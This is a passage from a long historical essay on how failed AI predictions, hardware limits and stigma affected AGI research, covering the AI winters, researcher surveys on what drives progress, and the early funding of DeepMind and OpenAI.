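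Hardware limits also contributed to the failures in speech, robot vision and machine translation, though translation lacked the necessary ideas as well. The single-layer perceptron's obstacle was mathematical, and the makers of Lisp machines suffered because other computers had become too good.

AI lost credibility partly because its hardware was weak. Slow computers can explain why researchers failed to deliver. They can't explain why researchers made the promises in the first place, since anyone who promises a result by a certain date is also promising that computers will be fast enough by then. Moravec charged that colleagues hid the inadequacy of their computers. If they did, that would link the weak hardware to the promises, because funders who knew how much faster computers had to become might have expected less.

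Some researchers recognised the problem at the time. Claude Shannon, whom Muehlhauser quotes at length, said in 1961 that recognising patterns and translating languages might require a new type of computer. In 1963 he compared the brain's neurons, which he put at about ten billion, with the few thousand in the best simulated networks. He added that even with ten billion circuit elements, nobody would know how to connect them. Shannon expected both hardware and a lack of ideas to hold AI back, and he made no dramatic forecast.

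### What six cases can establish

Historians chose these cases because funding was cut, which makes overclaiming look more dangerous than it may have been. A fair test would also count the several overclaims that did no visible harm or attracted funding. Years of government support followed the Georgetown demonstration, the *Life* article may have helped the Stanford robot group, and Japan's promises led Britain and the United States to spend heavily on AI.

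The cases also influenced one another. Lighthill cited the American review of machine translation as evidence against AI, and the Alvey programme restored funding that Lighthill's report had helped to cut. The six cases therefore provide less evidence than six unrelated ones would, and they are far too few for a statistical estimate of how much harm an overclaim does.

Case histories can still show that a mechanism exists. Lighthill, writing for a funder, named failed predictions as one of the field's problems and singled out general-purpose AI as the least promising part. His report is direct evidence for one step in the argument about reputation, in one country with a small share of the world's AI research. Elsewhere, the connection between failed predictions and the damage to the field is weaker, because military priorities, rivalry between approaches or commercial competition would have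 caused much of that damage anyway.

None of the cases shows directly how long the cuts delayed progress. Neural networks are the most likely example of a real delay. Paul Werbos described how to train them with backpropagation in his 1974 doctoral thesis, but the method became widely known only in 1986. With more money and more people in the field, someone might have noticed it up to 12 years earlier. But they would have had to test it on 1970s computers, on which even LeCun's small digit reader would have run very slowly.

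## The standing of AGI research beside narrow AI

The funding cuts show what some governments thought of AI. It is harder to find out whether researchers avoided working on general intelligence, and whether embarrassment was the reason. The evidence is mostly the recollections of a few people, most of whom had a reason to tell the story.

### What researchers remember

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, finished her doctorate in 1990, during the second AI winter. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) recalls being advised to leave the term "artificial intelligence" off her job applications. She had little to gain from saying so, though it fits her paper's argument that overconfident predictions repeatedly lead to disappointment in the field. Her account is good evidence that the name of the whole field had become a liability. But someone who built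 expert systems might have received the same advice, so it doesn't show that general intelligence had a worse reputation than narrow AI.

Nils Nilsson, who directed work on the robot Shakey and later chaired Stanford's computer science department, is a better witness on that point. His 2005 essay *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* argued for general systems that people could teach to do any job. The philosopher Nick Bostrom quotes him in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that the programmer Santilli reproduces. Nilsson complained that concern for "respectability" had had "a stultifying effect on some AI researchers". He had heard colleagues argue that AI had finally made solid progress and that they should not risk the field's reputation. He thought this caution had pushed them towards aids to human thought and away from machines with human-level intelligence. Bostrom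 adds that Marvin Minsky, John McCarthy and Patrick Winston said similar things.

Nilsson reported a fear of losing status, which is close to stigma in the strict sense. As an emeritus professor, he risked little by speaking up. But he and the others had spent their careers on the original goal, and they may have harshly judged the people who dropped it.

Nilsson also gave a kinder explanation in *Routes to the Summit*, a summary of a talk he gave roughly fifty years after the field began, which compares AI researchers to mountaineers. Some gave up the climb because they thought it nobler to use their equipment to help people along the way. Others "detoured into green valleys" because their new methods worked so well on problems in biology, business and defence. These people left because the work elsewhere was rewarding, and they might have left even if everyone had admired the researchers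 who stayed.

Academic careers rewarded early results too. Douglas Lenat taught at Stanford before 1984, when he began Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge in a form computers could use. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Cyc and the Quest to Solve Common Sense Reasoning in AI*, he recalls that his colleagues' language programs, robots and expert systems had impressive early successes and then kept hitting the same "brick wall". An early success might be enough for a journal article, so a researcher who only needed publications could stop there. Lenat was explaining why he had left to do something harder, but the incentive he described is familiar in most sciences and does not depend on shame.

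Shane Legg, who helped to coin the term AGI, told TIME that two people had thought he was "pretty crazy" to make his early forecast of when AGI would arrive, and that neither thinks so now. The host of the Google DeepMind podcast introduces him as someone who talked about AGI when it was still, in his words, "the lunatic fringe". Demis Hassabis, with whom he founded DeepMind, has also recalled in interviews that academics used to roll their eyes at the idea. Both men became famous by pursuing AGI, and their story is more impressive if almost nobody believed them. But Legg began a doctorate in 2003 and won a notable prize for his thesis, "Machine Super Intelligence", so at least some academics were willing to reward work on the subject.

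In his account of the field, Pei Wang described general-purpose systems as becoming "less taboo" between 2004 and 2007, when he was campaigning for them himself. He had his own design for a general reasoning system, NARS, and complained in a 2006 paper that AI "is not what it should be". He supports the "less taboo" claim with a list of books, special issues and meetings. The list is good evidence of growing interest, but he names nobody who suffered for working on general intelligence before then.

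### Embarrassment or judgement

A researcher may avoid AGI because colleagues would laugh, or because she has concluded that nobody knows how to build it. The number of researchers who stayed away cannot show which reason was more common.

Some of the testimony helps to separate stigma from reasoned doubt. Mitchell was advised to change two words, not her research, so the advice can only have been about reputation. Goertzel's report that academics were more interested in general intelligence than they liked to admit also suggests stigma. But the people who thought Legg was crazy changed their minds when the evidence changed, as one would expect of people with reasoned doubts. They were also reacting to a forecast of the late 2020s, which someone around 2000 could have thought far too early while still respecting AGI as a goal.

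Mitchell herself has reasoned doubts. She criticises what the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called the first-step fallacy, the belief that any improvement in a narrow program is progress along a continuous path to general intelligence. Dreyfus's brother Stuart compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the Moon. Mitchell thinks the obstacle has always been common sense, which people use without noticing and so find hard to put into a program. She cites, as an example of the fallacy, a description of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as a step towards general intelligence. But the same approach led to much more general models within a few years, which weakens her example.

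Mitchell's argument is compatible with AGI research. If narrow successes don't add up to general intelligence, anyone who wants general intelligence has to work on it directly, as AGI researchers were saying. Pennachin and Goertzel argued that the best way to build one aspect of a mind in isolation is often very different from the best way to build it as part of a whole. They and Mitchell drew opposite conclusions about how soon the work might succeed.

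Doubt about AGI and the field's low standing could also reinforce each other. In August 2006, *A.I. Gone Awry*, by the computer scientist Peter Kassan, criticized the whole enterprise in *Skeptic*, a magazine best known for debunking pseudoscience. Its subtitle calls artificial intelligence a "futile quest", and the magazine's editor introduced the article as a review of the many reasons why the problem was harder than anyone had anticipated. Those reasons deserve an answer on their merits, but a reader who met them in such a magazine might well have dismissed human-level AI as pseudoscience.

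### Eight objections and the replies

Kassan's article appeared three months after the first AGI workshop, which about 40 researchers attended in Washington on 20 and 21 May 2006. In their *Introduction* to the proceedings, Wang and Goertzel (2006) answered eight objections they often heard: nobody can build AGI; general intelligence doesn't exist; specialised systems work better than general ones; existing AI research already covers AGI; it is too early to start; AGI is hype; the research has produced little; and AGI would be dangerous. A sensible person could hold most of these objections, and only the charge of hype is mainly about reputation.

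Wang and Goertzel answered people who doubted that general intelligence exists by saying that they meant a system with "the potential to solve any problem in any domain, given proper experience", not one that could solve every kind of problem. Pennachin and Goertzel had already conceded that human intelligence is "not all that general". Most people, for example, estimate probabilities poorly in the abstract but do much better when the same task involves a familiar social situation. People can still work through unfamiliar problems slowly, with tools such as mathematics, and this ability was the kind of generality the AGI researchers wanted. Wang and Goertzel's reply is convincing, though "potential" and "proper experience" are vague enough that it would be hard to show that a given system had failed to meet this definition.

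AGI researchers largely accepted that a program built for one task will do that task better than a general one. They wanted general systems for problems that nobody had prepared for. They conceded more than they needed to, because general language models now beat many older programs written for a single language task. In chess, though, specialised programs still play far better than language models.

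The claim that AI already included AGI was true of the field's original aims but not of its daily work. Wang says many of his colleagues see AGI as AI in its original sense, with the "G" added because work on specific problems had taken over the name. An early literature survey supports him. Only 27 of its 996 AI references were directly about making machines that behave like humans, though that description is narrower than AGI.

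The most important objection was that AGI research was premature, because someone could accept the replies to every other objection and still decide to wait. Many researchers expected to solve perception, reasoning, learning and other problems separately and combine the solutions later. The AGI researchers answered that parts designed without a plan for the whole would not fit together. In hindsight, both sides were partly right. None of the designs presented in 2006 led to today's general models, and the transformer did not appear until 2017. But BlueGene/L already had enough computing power to train GPT-2, so the research was not premature in every respect.

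The AGI researchers' best defence against the charge of hype was how cautiously they wrote. Pennachin and Goertzel said that none of the approaches in their book had been "terribly successful yet" in AGI terms, that researchers' hunches about their own projects had a poor record, and that many of the contributors had to be seriously wrong, since they contradicted each other. In saying so, they also conceded most of the charge that the research was not fruitful. Goertzel weakened the defence against hype by also saying in 2007 that powerful AGI could quite possibly arrive by 2020 with enough funding, which gave readers who remembered Simon's forecasts some reason to be wary.

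Unlike the other objections, the objection about danger assumes that AGI can succeed. Wang reports that most AGI researchers expect their work to benefit humanity, and he argues that solving the remaining safety problems requires faster research. People who fear AGI are unlikely to accept that argument, but they have no reason to look down on the field.

### How many people worked on AGI

AGI researchers began holding their own conferences in 2008 and started a journal in 2009, because mainstream AI researchers had not widely accepted their view. This gave them somewhere to publish, but also let most AI researchers ignore them.

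The fullest count of AGI projects comes from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank that studies threats to humanity. Its *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found 72 active projects, up from 45 in its 2017 survey. Most of the difference is due to better searching. The 2020 survey added Crunchbase, a directory of companies, and GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and it raised the 2017 figure to 70. The number of projects therefore barely changed over those three years, while interest in AI as a whole grew rapidly.

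To qualify, a project had to describe its aim as AGI or be trying to build something that people would consider AGI, human-level intelligence or superintelligence. It also had to have shown some public activity in the previous three years, but a blog post was enough, even if it showed no progress. The researchers judged a project's size mainly by its number of full-time staff.

| Size of project | Approximate full-time staff | Projects in 2017 (revised) | Projects in 2020 |
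|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 5 or fewer | 28 | 30 |
| Small to medium | 5 to 15 | 21 | 23 |
| Medium | 15 to 30 | 15 | 13 |
| Medium to large | 30 to 50 | 2 | 2 |
| Large | 50 or more | 4 | 4 |

Almost three quarters of the 2020 projects had no more than about 15 people, and the smallest were hobbies that took up less than one person's working time. The four large projects were DeepMind, OpenAI and two attempts to simulate the brain, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project. If all the others had been at the upper end of their size ranges, they would have employed just under 1,000 people in total. Voss and Jovanović put the number of AI researchers in the tens of thousands.

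These counts depend heavily on how projects described themselves. Fitzgerald and colleagues left out work on deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, unless the researchers explicitly said they were trying to build AGI, because it would otherwise have dominated the results. They therefore classed Google Brain as narrow AI, although several of the transformer's inventors worked there. They did count Cyc and Soar, a long-running model of human thinking, although Pennachin and Goertzel had written in 2006 that Cyc had strayed from "a pure AGI direction" and that Soar seemed to have retreated from the goal of human-level intelligence. The survey is a good guide to how many people were willing to name AGI as their goal, but a poor guide to how much research was contributing to it.

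Fitzgerald and colleagues mention that a series of AI events sponsored by the Obama White House in 2016 avoided any association with AGI. Yet by 2020 they had found 39 projects, most of them small companies, that advertised a focus on AGI but showed little or no sign of working on it. They suggest that AGI may have become a "valuable brand". The number of academic AGI projects fell from 21 in 2017 to 15 in 2020, but this seems to be mainly because the professors in charge retired or moved to other AI work.

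### Changing the name

Researchers have argued about the name "artificial intelligence" since the field began. Herbert Simon, Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw called their early work "complex information processing", and Simon later said he might have preferred a different name for the field. The field didn't have a bad reputation yet, so avoiding one is unlikely to have been their reason.

By the 1980s that motive was plausible. In the 1984 warning that Mitchell quotes, Drew McDermott imagined what would happen if funding collapsed: "Everybody hurriedly changes the names of their research projects to something else." Mitchell reports that when machine learning grew in the 1990s and 2000s, its practitioners were often quick to distinguish it from the discredited field of AI. Machine learning drew more on statistics than on psychology and mostly aimed at specific tasks, so the new name also fairly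 described a change in the work.

Other names are just as hard to interpret. Britain's Alvey programme funded AI as "intelligent knowledge-based systems", and in 1998 the University of Edinburgh merged its Department of Artificial Intelligence with computer science and cognitive science under the name "informatics". Both names avoided the word "artificial", but "knowledge-based systems" described the expert systems that people were building at the time, and "informatics" suited a department that covered much more than AI.

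Counts of "AI" activity overstate how much research stopped after the mid-1980s, because some of it continued under other names. Attendance at AI conferences was roughly flat from 1995 into the 2000s, far below its mid-1980s peak, but by then many people who would once have called their work AI were attending conferences on machine learning, vision or language.

In *From Where AI Is Now to Human-Level AI*, McCarthy worried about a different kind of redefinition. He wrote that slow progress and the demand to exploit existing results had led many people to redefine AI in ways that ruled out human-level intelligence, for example by leaving part of each task to a person. He thought that taking such definitions seriously held back progress, "especially by students". A student who learns that AI means building specialised tools may never consider the general problem, even without the threat of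 ridicule. McCarthy gave no figures to support this, and they would be hard to collect.

### When success stops counting

AI can also lose standing when it succeeds. Reading printed text and recognising speech were once central problems in AI, but people came to regard them as ordinary engineering after reliable products could do them. This is the AI effect, the habit of no longer saying a task requires intelligence when a machine can do it. The computer scientist Larry Tesler is usually credited with the saying that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet.

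The effect makes the field's record look worse than it is. If problems stop counting as AI once they are solved, only the unsolved ones remain, and a funder who looks at the list will see decades of failure. James Allen, a researcher on language understanding, offered a psychological explanation in *AI Growing Up* (1998). He argued that people assume a machine that plays excellent chess must be superintelligent, find this threatening and "feel they have to put down work" of that kind. He thought they might be much calmer about a machine that understood language, although language is the harder problem. He was partly right. Hundreds of millions of people took to chatbots quickly, but many critics said the models were only doing statistics.

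Changing the definition is sometimes justified, however. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion but could do nothing else, so it was reasonable to conclude that chess had been a poor test of intelligence. The AI effect is unfair only when people reject a test because a machine passed it, and would have accepted the test if the machine had failed.

Nilsson's 2005 essay proposed a test that would be harder to reject. Under his "employment test", quoted in MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013), a machine with human-level intelligence should be able to do the jobs people are paid to do. An employer who replaces a worker with a program doesn't care whether anyone calls the program intelligent. The definition can also matter commercially. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes an October 2025 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI that requires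 an independent panel of experts to verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI. The panel would need to settle on a definition, which the field had failed to do for 70 years.

### The low years of neural networks

Neural networks are the clearest example of research that had low standing and later proved essential. Mitchell says that before about 2010 deep learning was in a "backwater position" within machine learning. In 2004 Geoffrey Hinton persuaded the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research to fund a small programme that kept several leading researchers in touch. In 2007 the organisers of the main conference on neural computation rejected a proposed workshop on deep learning, and the researchers held an unofficial one nearby.

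Other researchers had good reasons to doubt neural networks at first. Mitchell writes that the networks of the 1980s and 1990s worked well on fairly simple examples but failed on complex problems. This was true on the computers of the time, which were far too slow to train anything like AlexNet. Rival methods, such as support-vector machines, were easier to train and often did as well or better on the small datasets then available, so they were a sensible choice for a young researcher in 1998.

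The field's mistake was to keep doubting neural networks after computers had changed. By about 2007 programmers could use graphics chips for general calculation fairly easily, and by 2010 Cireșan's group had set a record in digit recognition by running old methods on such a chip. Most of the field accepted neural networks only after the ImageNet contest of 2012. It might have done so a few years earlier if it had reconsidered its doubts as hardware improved. The low standing of neural networks therefore probably caused some delay, but much less than the two decades between LeCun's digit reader and AlexNet would suggest.

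This was also a judgement against a method, not general intelligence. Most neural-network researchers in those years worked on narrow tasks, and that work helped the method survive. In 1998 LeCun and his colleagues reported that a commercial system built around their networks was reading several million cheques a day.

### Whether the detour delayed AGI

People who regret the turn to narrow AI argue that it drew most of the field's talent into work that did not lead toward AGI. Wang, Steunebrink and Thórisson write in *What Should AGI Learn From AI & CogSci?* that AI and cognitive science both narrowed their focus for "perhaps understandable" reasons, but that this greatly reduced the potential of each. If Pennachin and Goertzel were right that separately designed parts don't fit together, decades of work on the parts would have brought AGI only slightly nearer.

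The history of language models is strong evidence against this. In the 1970s, speech recognition researchers at IBM developed statistical language models and perplexity, still a standard measure of how well a model predicts text. Attention, the transformer's central mechanism, came from work on machine translation in 2014. In 2015, translation researchers introduced a common way of splitting rare words into pieces, and image recognition researchers introduced the shortcut connections that make very deep networks trainable. None of these researchers needed to aim for AGI. The parts fitted together because they all belonged to neural networks or could feed text into them, so designers didn't have to reconcile the separate schools of AI that had caused so much trouble in Novamente.

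Narrow tasks also told researchers quickly whether an idea worked. Researchers can score a translation system within days, while the designer of a whole mind may wait years to find out which part is wrong. Voss and Jovanović object that early versions of an AGI would do badly on such tests, so scores would steer people away from them. They may be right, but then it is also hard to tell a promising early AGI from a failed one. They admit that after decades of work, no cognitive architecture (a design for a complete mind) has shown enough commercial promise for wide adoption or generous funding. They blame a shortage of money, but also inefficient designs and the lack of a deep theory of learning.

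Still, someone had to decide to use the parts for something general. "Attention Is All You Need" presented the transformer in 2017 as a better translation system. A year later OpenAI, whose declared aim was AGI, used the same design to train the first GPT model, and then built larger versions. This might have taken longer if everyone in the field had been embarrassed by the goal of AGI, but by 2018 at least two well-funded laboratories were not.

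In *Eye on the Prize*, Nilsson (1995) wrote that specialised programs had replaced general ones as the main work of AI, but he thought the field was about to return to general ones. He predicted that programs with general, humanlike competence would use the specialised ones as tools, "much like humans do". The return came much later than he expected, but present-day language models do call on calculators, search engines and proof checkers. On Nilsson's view, the narrow programs were never wasted, even where the general system did not use their methods.

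Hardware limits how much delay the stigma could have caused. On the computers of the 1990s, a transformer would have had only a modest advantage over older networks, so a larger and more confident AGI community would probably have gained little from inventing it then. By 2005 a supercomputer could have trained GPT-2, but the transformer wasn't published until 2017. For much of that time, researchers also lacked cheap chips for experiments and large collections of text. If low standing delayed the field substantially, the delay was probably some part of those twelve years. In *Routes to the Summit*, written near the start of that period, Nilsson noted that much faster and cheaper computers were already letting more researchers "try out new strategies more quickly".

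## What surveys of AI researchers say about hardware and about AGI as a goal

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023 about what had caused recent progress in the field. It asked them to imagine that one input, such as researchers or cheap computers, had been scarcer over the past decade, and to estimate how much less progress AI would have made.

### Five inputs, cut one at a time

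AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) asked each person three of five versions of the question, picked at random. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) asked about the same five inputs. The 2022 survey as a whole drew 738 responses, a response rate of 17%. Both surveys went to authors at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. The table gives the median estimates of lost progress.

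| Imagined change | Less progress, 2016 | Answers, 2016 | Less progress, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the researcher effort | 30% | 71 | 25% |
| Computing costs fall 5-fold instead of 20-fold | 50% | 64 | 60% |
| Half the work on training data | 40% | 71 | 50% |
| Half the funding | 40% | 68 | 35% |
| Half the progress in algorithms | 50% | 59 | 50% |

The 2023 survey covered six publication venues and drew 2,778 responses, 15% of the people it reached. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) charts the answers to this question rather than listing medians. A smaller fall in computing costs again had the largest estimated effect, while halving researcher effort or algorithmic progress had the smallest. Algorithms had tied for first place in 2016, but with about 60 answers per question that year, a ten-point difference could easily be chance. More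 consistently, cheap hardware came first or joint first in every survey, and researcher effort came last or close to it.

That ranking gives some support to people who blame slow computers, and less to people who blame stigma. If losing half of all researchers would have reduced progress by only a quarter, then scaring people away from the field should have slowed it only moderately. But the respondents were thinking of a field of thousands, and losing half of the 40 or so people who came to the first AGI workshop might have slowed progress far more.

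Grace and colleagues think the fairly even answers count against the common view that cheap computing is the dominant driver of AI progress. But AI Impacts asked about the price of computing, not the amount used. Most of the growth in training compute came from higher spending, so a respondent could believe that compute explains nearly all AI progress and still answer that slower price falls would have mattered little.

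### Problems with the question

Respondents had to imagine a larger cut in hardware than in researchers. The number of researchers was halved, whereas computing became only 5 times cheaper instead of 20, leaving it four times as expensive as it would otherwise have been. Hardware might have come first because of this difference. The 2016 survey also gave example answers, including 75% for hardware and 50% for researchers, and people's estimates tend to move towards numbers they have just read.

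The 2022 medians also add up to a surprisingly large 220%. If five separate inputs each contributed a share of progress, halving them one at a time would remove half of each share, and the losses would add up to 50%. If every input were a strict bottleneck, each halving would reduce progress by 50%, and the losses would add up to 250%. The answers are much nearer the second case, as if researchers thought that hardware, data, money and ideas are of little use without each other. Some of the excess over 50% is double counting, though, because funding pays for researchers and chips, and researchers write the algorithms.

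A rough check against Epoch AI's growth estimates suggests that the 2023 respondents were wrong to rank hardware above algorithms. The compute used in the largest training runs grew about 4.4-fold a year, or nearly three-million-fold in a decade. If chips had ended the decade four times as expensive and spending had been the same, developers would have had a quarter of the compute and been less than a year behind. Better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold a year, or 59,000-fold in a decade. With half that progress on a logarithmic scale, the reduction would have been only 243-fold, and developers would have needed about 243 times as much compute for the same result, a far greater setback than the more expensive chips.

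The researchers could still be right. Expensive chips might have delayed experiments such as AlexNet, which led companies to spend more and showed researchers which methods to pursue. Some of the best methods also help much less without a lot of compute, as Gundlach and colleagues found for transformers. "25% less progress" also has no fixed meaning, because AI Impacts told respondents in 2016 that progress was an imprecise concept and that they should use their own idea of it, which need not be logarithmic.

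Grace and colleagues suspect that some respondents misread the question, because many more than expected answered 0% or 100%. It is hard to believe that halving progress in algorithms would have made no difference, or that AI would have made no progress with half the funding.

Many respondents had not worked in the field for the whole decade, as half of those asked in 2023 had been in their area for five years or less. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), researchers with more than 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part as the average person contacted, so the survey probably underrepresents those who remembered the field before its boom.

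A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that the response rate was low and that researchers who don't worry about AI risk may never have opened the survey. The invitations described the subject only vaguely, which should have reduced this problem, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the 2025 journal version by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that most groups responded at similar rates. Even if worried researchers were overrepresented, they might not rank hardware differently from the others.

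The wording of questions is a bigger concern. In 2023 the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When AI Impacts asked other respondents about every occupation instead of every task, the date for a 50% chance was 2116. The two questions mean nearly the same thing, yet the gap exceeded 60 years in all three surveys. If a small change of wording can move a forecast that far, a difference of 10 or 20 points between hardware and algorithms is weak evidence of what researchers think.

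A 2024 survey may provide a fourth set of answers. In July 2025 Katja Grace wrote, in reply to AlexChalk's *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025), that its results "should be out soon".

### Unlimited computing

For *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee asked people at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018 how much progress would speed up if all researchers had unlimited computing resources. Of the 164 people who completed the survey, 51.2% expected the pace to at least double.

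Gruetzemacher and colleagues stress how widely respondents agreed that infinite computing power would have a positive effect. But doubling the pace of progress would be a modest gain, given infinite computers. A respondent who expected a doubling was in effect attributing half the delay to computers and half to people. Nearly half of the respondents expected less than a doubling.

However, it is hard to know how respondents understood the question. With literally unlimited compute, a program could search through every program up to a given length, as AIXItl does, and need almost no insight. Anyone who took the question that way should have predicted an enormous acceleration. Most respondents were presumably imagining a very large cluster with no queue, and they may also have been thinking of their own narrow projects rather than AGI.

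The sample leaned towards people interested in general intelligence, as 45 of the 164 respondents came from a joint meeting on human-level AI that included the annual AGI conference. After adjusting for occupation, region and gender, Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that these 45 expected a single system able to do 99% of paid human tasks in less than half the time the other respondents did. They do not report whether the two groups also disagreed about unlimited compute.

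### What researchers think of AGI

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) is the main scientific society for AI. Its March 2025 report on the future of AI research (AAAI 2025), by a panel of 24 researchers, includes a survey of 475 people. According to The Decoder, 67% of respondents were from academia and 53% were from North America. Another 19% worked for companies, according to van der Weij's summary of the results on LessWrong.

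In the survey, 76% of respondents said that scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. This is the clearest sign that most researchers thought AGI needed new ideas, though they could also have believed that it needed bigger computers.

News reports made the result sound more specific or more damning than it was. TechSpot said the question was about adding computing power and data to current models, though "approaches" covers more than that. Gizmodo's headline, "AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI", went further, since a researcher who thinks scaling will not be enough may still consider it a necessary part of the right path.

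The respondents also had some stake in the answer. University researchers usually cannot afford the largest training runs, so their work matters more if scaling is not enough. Companies that sell or raise money for ever larger models benefit if scaling is enough, but their researchers made up less than a fifth of the sample.

When the survey also asked about priorities, 77% of respondents preferred designing AI systems with "an acceptable risk-benefit profile", and 23% preferred "the direct pursuit of AGI". If everyone answered, about 110 people in a largely academic sample chose AGI as the priority. That would have been remarkable in 2005, when Nils Nilsson was complaining about his colleagues' concern for respectability.

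The other 77% did not necessarily look down on AGI. Respondents had to choose between AGI and a sensible balance of risks and benefits, and someone who greatly respects AGI research might choose the balance because she thinks AGI is dangerous. Measuring stigma would need different questions, such as whether respondents would advise a student to write a thesis on AGI or mention AGI in a grant application.

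In the 2016 survey, conducted before AGI became fashionable, AI Impacts asked researchers what outsiders most often misunderstood about AI. Of the 74 who described a misunderstanding, thirteen said that people underestimated how far away AGI was at the current rate, and only two said that people overestimated the distance to strong AI, another name for much the same thing. These are opinions about how difficult AGI is and don't show that researchers were embarrassed by it, but researchers who think outsiders expect too much have a reason to avoid the subject in public.

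### Answers that events have overtaken

Respondents to AI Impacts' 2023 survey thought it would take 22 years before AI had an even chance of proving theorems fit for top mathematics journals, and 27 years before it had the same chance of solving a long-standing open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a LessWrong analysis (djbinder, 2026), counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. Both forecasts now look far too late, even though some of these results may not meet the survey's requirement that the AI work without further human input.

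The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and successful forecasters. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one edition of the test before the institute published the forecasts. The problems change over time, so later scores could be lower. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* is based on a survey run from 20 April to 11 May 2026, which asked the panel again about the timing of advanced AI.

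Researchers have also overestimated how fast compute would grow. Respondents to a survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues gave a probability of over 75% that the compute used for landmark AI systems would keep doubling every 3.5 months for ten years. That is almost 11-fold growth a year, but compute for leading language models has actually grown about fivefold a year. Over the eight years to 2026, the difference compounds to a factor of several hundred.

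The AAAI respondents' answer about scaling is harder to judge, because they said only that scaling would probably not reach AGI, and people still disagree about whether anything has. Reasoning models had appeared by September 2024, so training them counts as a current approach, and developers have since made a lot of progress by scaling up that training. The Decoder reports that the panel's researchers saw weaknesses in long-term planning, continuous learning and memory of past events. Planning now looks like a much weaker objection, because AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

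These errors concern how fast AI improves and how fast compute grows. A respondent has to relate the two to say how much hardware mattered, so the errors may make those answers less reliable, even though someone can forecast badly and still understand the past.

### The people nobody asked

The 2023 survey went only to researchers who had published at a leading AI venue the year before. This excluded the people best placed to report stigma, those who left because of it, such as a student who gave up on general intelligence in 1975 because a supervisor laughed at it, or a programmer who left for a bank in 1990. Researchers who joined after 2012 found a field with plenty of money and prestige, and they have little reason to think that its reputation ever held it back.

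The surveys also cover the wrong period for the historical question. AI Impacts asked about the decade before each survey, so the earliest year any respondent had to consider was about 2006. Most of the delay that people attribute to slow computers or a bad reputation would have happened before then. Cheap hardware might have mattered much more in 1985, when nobody could train a large network, or much less if nobody would have known how to use it.

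A better survey would use old lists of doctoral students, rejected grant applications or conference attendees to include people who left the field as well as those who stayed. Its questions would cover what they had wanted to work on, why they stopped, and whether a faster computer would have changed their minds. It would need to happen soon, because the students of the 1970s are now in their seventies.

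## How AGI research gained money and standing after 2010

In 2010 a company that openly wanted to build AGI raised about £2 million. In November 2026 Anthropic raised about $117.6 billion by selling shares. This change tests the claim that the stigma of lost credibility had held AGI back. If it had, something must have removed that stigma or made it irrelevant. The order of events helps to show whether that was better results, a new kind of funder or new promises.

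### Believers first, then results

Demis Hassabis introduced DeepMind to the public in August 2010, at a San Francisco conference for people who expected machine intelligence to overtake human intelligence. Hodson writes in *DeepMind and Google* that Hassabis had spent a year trying to get invited because he wanted to meet Peter Thiel, the billionaire who funded the conference. A year earlier, Thiel had said he worried that AGI would take too long to arrive. He provided £1.4 million of the £2 million that DeepMind raised. Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, invested later. A commenter on the forum post *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, who is evidently Tallinn, writes that his fund joined only in the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company.

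DeepMind had no results to show in 2010. Its first money came from a few rich people who already shared its founders' goal and did not need the approval of academics. The low standing of AGI research therefore didn't prevent the company from starting, though it may have kept it small. Peter Thiel, one of these investors, had been rich since eBay bought PayPal in 2002, so someone could perhaps have started a similar company several years earlier. It would have had slower chips and no recent breakthrough to interest a larger buyer.

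The breakthrough came in 2012, when AlexNet won the ImageNet contest. Google bought the small company that Geoffrey Hinton and his two students had formed around that work, and Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating the sale of DeepMind. In December 2013 DeepMind published a paper on a program that had learned seven Atari video games from the screen's pixels and the score, and beat an expert human player at three. Google completed the purchase a month later for $600 million, by Hodson's account. The negotiations were well advanced before the Atari paper appeared, so Google was probably responding to AlexNet and to work it had seen privately.

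Hassabis turned down a higher offer from Facebook, according to Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma* (2026). He told the magazine that he expected Google to speed up his progress towards AGI mostly because of its "enormous compute power". This is good evidence that hardware already constrained an AGI laboratory in 2014, although he has worked for Google ever since and has reason to defend the sale. Google also tolerated large losses. Hodson reports that DeepMind lost £282 million in 2017, about 140 times what it had initially raised.

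### A billion dollars, mostly promised

Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others announced OpenAI on 11 December 2015, partly because they feared that Google would dominate AI. In the announcement (OpenAI, 2015), the founders cited deep learning's success in recognising objects and speech and in translating languages. They wrote that it was hard to predict when human-level AI might come within reach. They described AGI, without using the term, as human performance on virtually every intellectual task.

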